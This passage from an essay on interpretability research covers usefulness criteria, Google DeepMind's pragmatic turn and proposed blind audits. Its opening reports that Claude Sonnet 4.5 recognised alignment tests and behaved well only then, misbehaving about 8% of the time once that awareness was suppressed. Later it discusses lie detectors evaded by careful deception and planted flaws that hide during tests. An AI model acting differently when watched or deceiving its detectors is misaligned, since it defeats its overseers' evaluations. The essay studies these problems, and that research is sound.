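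The clearest success involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Access to the model's internals partly repaired an ordinary test that had stopped working.

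The researchers did this with little understanding of how the model recognised tests. They calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind also points out that changing a model's activations in such experiments can have side effects. The 8% is informative only if it reflects how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test, rather than bad behaviour caused by the intervention.

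### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to make usefulness a standard criterion for the whole field. They call a piece of interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions, for purposes outside interpretability, that they would not otherwise have made. They assess this along two dimensions:

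- Concreteness is how precisely the researchers state the action. "This could inform safety research" is vague, while instructions for removing a particular behaviour from a model are concrete.
- Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works.

For example, suppose the bank's developer discovers that the lending model relies on a customer number, and recommends deleting that column and retraining the model. The recommendation is concrete, but to validate it, the developer must show that the new model predicts repayment better for new applicants. Researchers often stop before this stage. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 76% of the papers they surveyed demonstrated or discussed some practical impact, but only 11% included a study with users.

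Some research does well on both dimensions. Orgad and colleagues cite a team that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Another team identified the demonstrations that were harming a robot's training, and matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the data.

Orgad and colleagues name five domains where they think interpretability has a particular advantage:

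- failures that persist as models get larger, such as hallucinations and bias;
- alignment, which includes checking whether a model has deceptive abilities or hidden backdoors;
- "surgical" repairs that change one behaviour without retraining the whole model;
- the design of new architectures, which now depends largely on trial and error;
- the translation of technical findings into terms that people such as radiologists can use.

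Their case is stronger for some of these than for others. For architecture, they cite the induction head, a mechanism that researchers found while studying how language models pick up patterns from a prompt. The finding influenced the design of Mamba, a newer kind of network. For alignment, they argue that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without looking inside it. If so, we need interpretability, but it doesn't follow that current methods are adequate. They accept that making targeted repairs to a model is not yet fully practical.

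They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with other techniques, not only with each other. A team that steers a model with an autoencoder should compare the result with prompting and fine-tuning, as *AxBench* did. This is good advice, though researchers still need a separate measure of success for each decision they hope to improve.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

The Google DeepMind team reached a similar position after changing its plans. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features. But the team could not say how accurate they had to be to be useful, and it learned more from trying them on tasks.

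In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) urged researchers to tie their work to tasks that give objective feedback and connect to a concrete safety goal. The team's written advice is to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only when those fail. The team allows for curiosity-led exploration but aims to limit it to about two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by results on tasks too.

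Other researchers think this undervalues basic science. Orgad and colleagues cite an essay by David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach creates bad incentives, because interpretability research takes extra work but has to compete with methods that avoid that work. The methods that score well survive, and they may not be the ones that teach us most about the model.

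Newton and Darwin are less helpful examples than they look, because we remember them for having succeeded, and many other people have pursued theories for years that led nowhere. But the general point is sound. Someone who had judged early work on induction heads by whether it beat prompting at some task would have missed its influence on Mamba.

The complaint about incentives is fair if researchers use the wrong test for a claim. A team that says its method is good for steering should have to beat prompting. But if it claims to have found how a network does arithmetic, it should instead have to predict what the network will do when someone changes one of its parts. Prompting is irrelevant to that claim, because a prompt can get the right answer without showing how the network found it. Google DeepMind accepts this kind of prediction as a task, so the two sides agree more than you would think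 from their slogans. They still disagree about how long to fund research that has passed such tests but has no use yet.

A high score on a task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. A researcher who understood how the model represents deception might anticipate this failure, which is one reason to seek more understanding than a high benchmark score requires.

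### What would favour either side

Blind audits could provide useful evidence. Researchers could plant flaws in a range of models and give one group of auditors only simple tools, such as prompts, linear classifiers and steering directions. A second group would also get the most detailed account possible of each network. Both groups would have the same total budget, and the second group's would have to cover producing that account. Some of the flaws should leave no trace in the training data, and some should disappear when the model detects signs of a test.

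The ambitious programme would gain support if the second group repeatedly found flaws that the first group missed, especially in the most capable models, or if a detailed account of a network correctly predicted a failure nobody had seen or planted. If the first group kept finding just as many flaws as models grew more capable, the pragmatists would have good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

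A failure in such audits would count only against the methods available at the time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes this allowance for autoencoders, since a future version might be useful even if current ones are not. But if every failure can be blamed on immature methods, no result could count against the ambitious programme. Its supporters could avoid this by naming milestones in advance that do not depend on practical use. For instance, they could say how soon they expect an autoencoder to recover most of the features in artificial data like that used by Korznikov and colleagues, where three of the four designs found fewer than one in ten.
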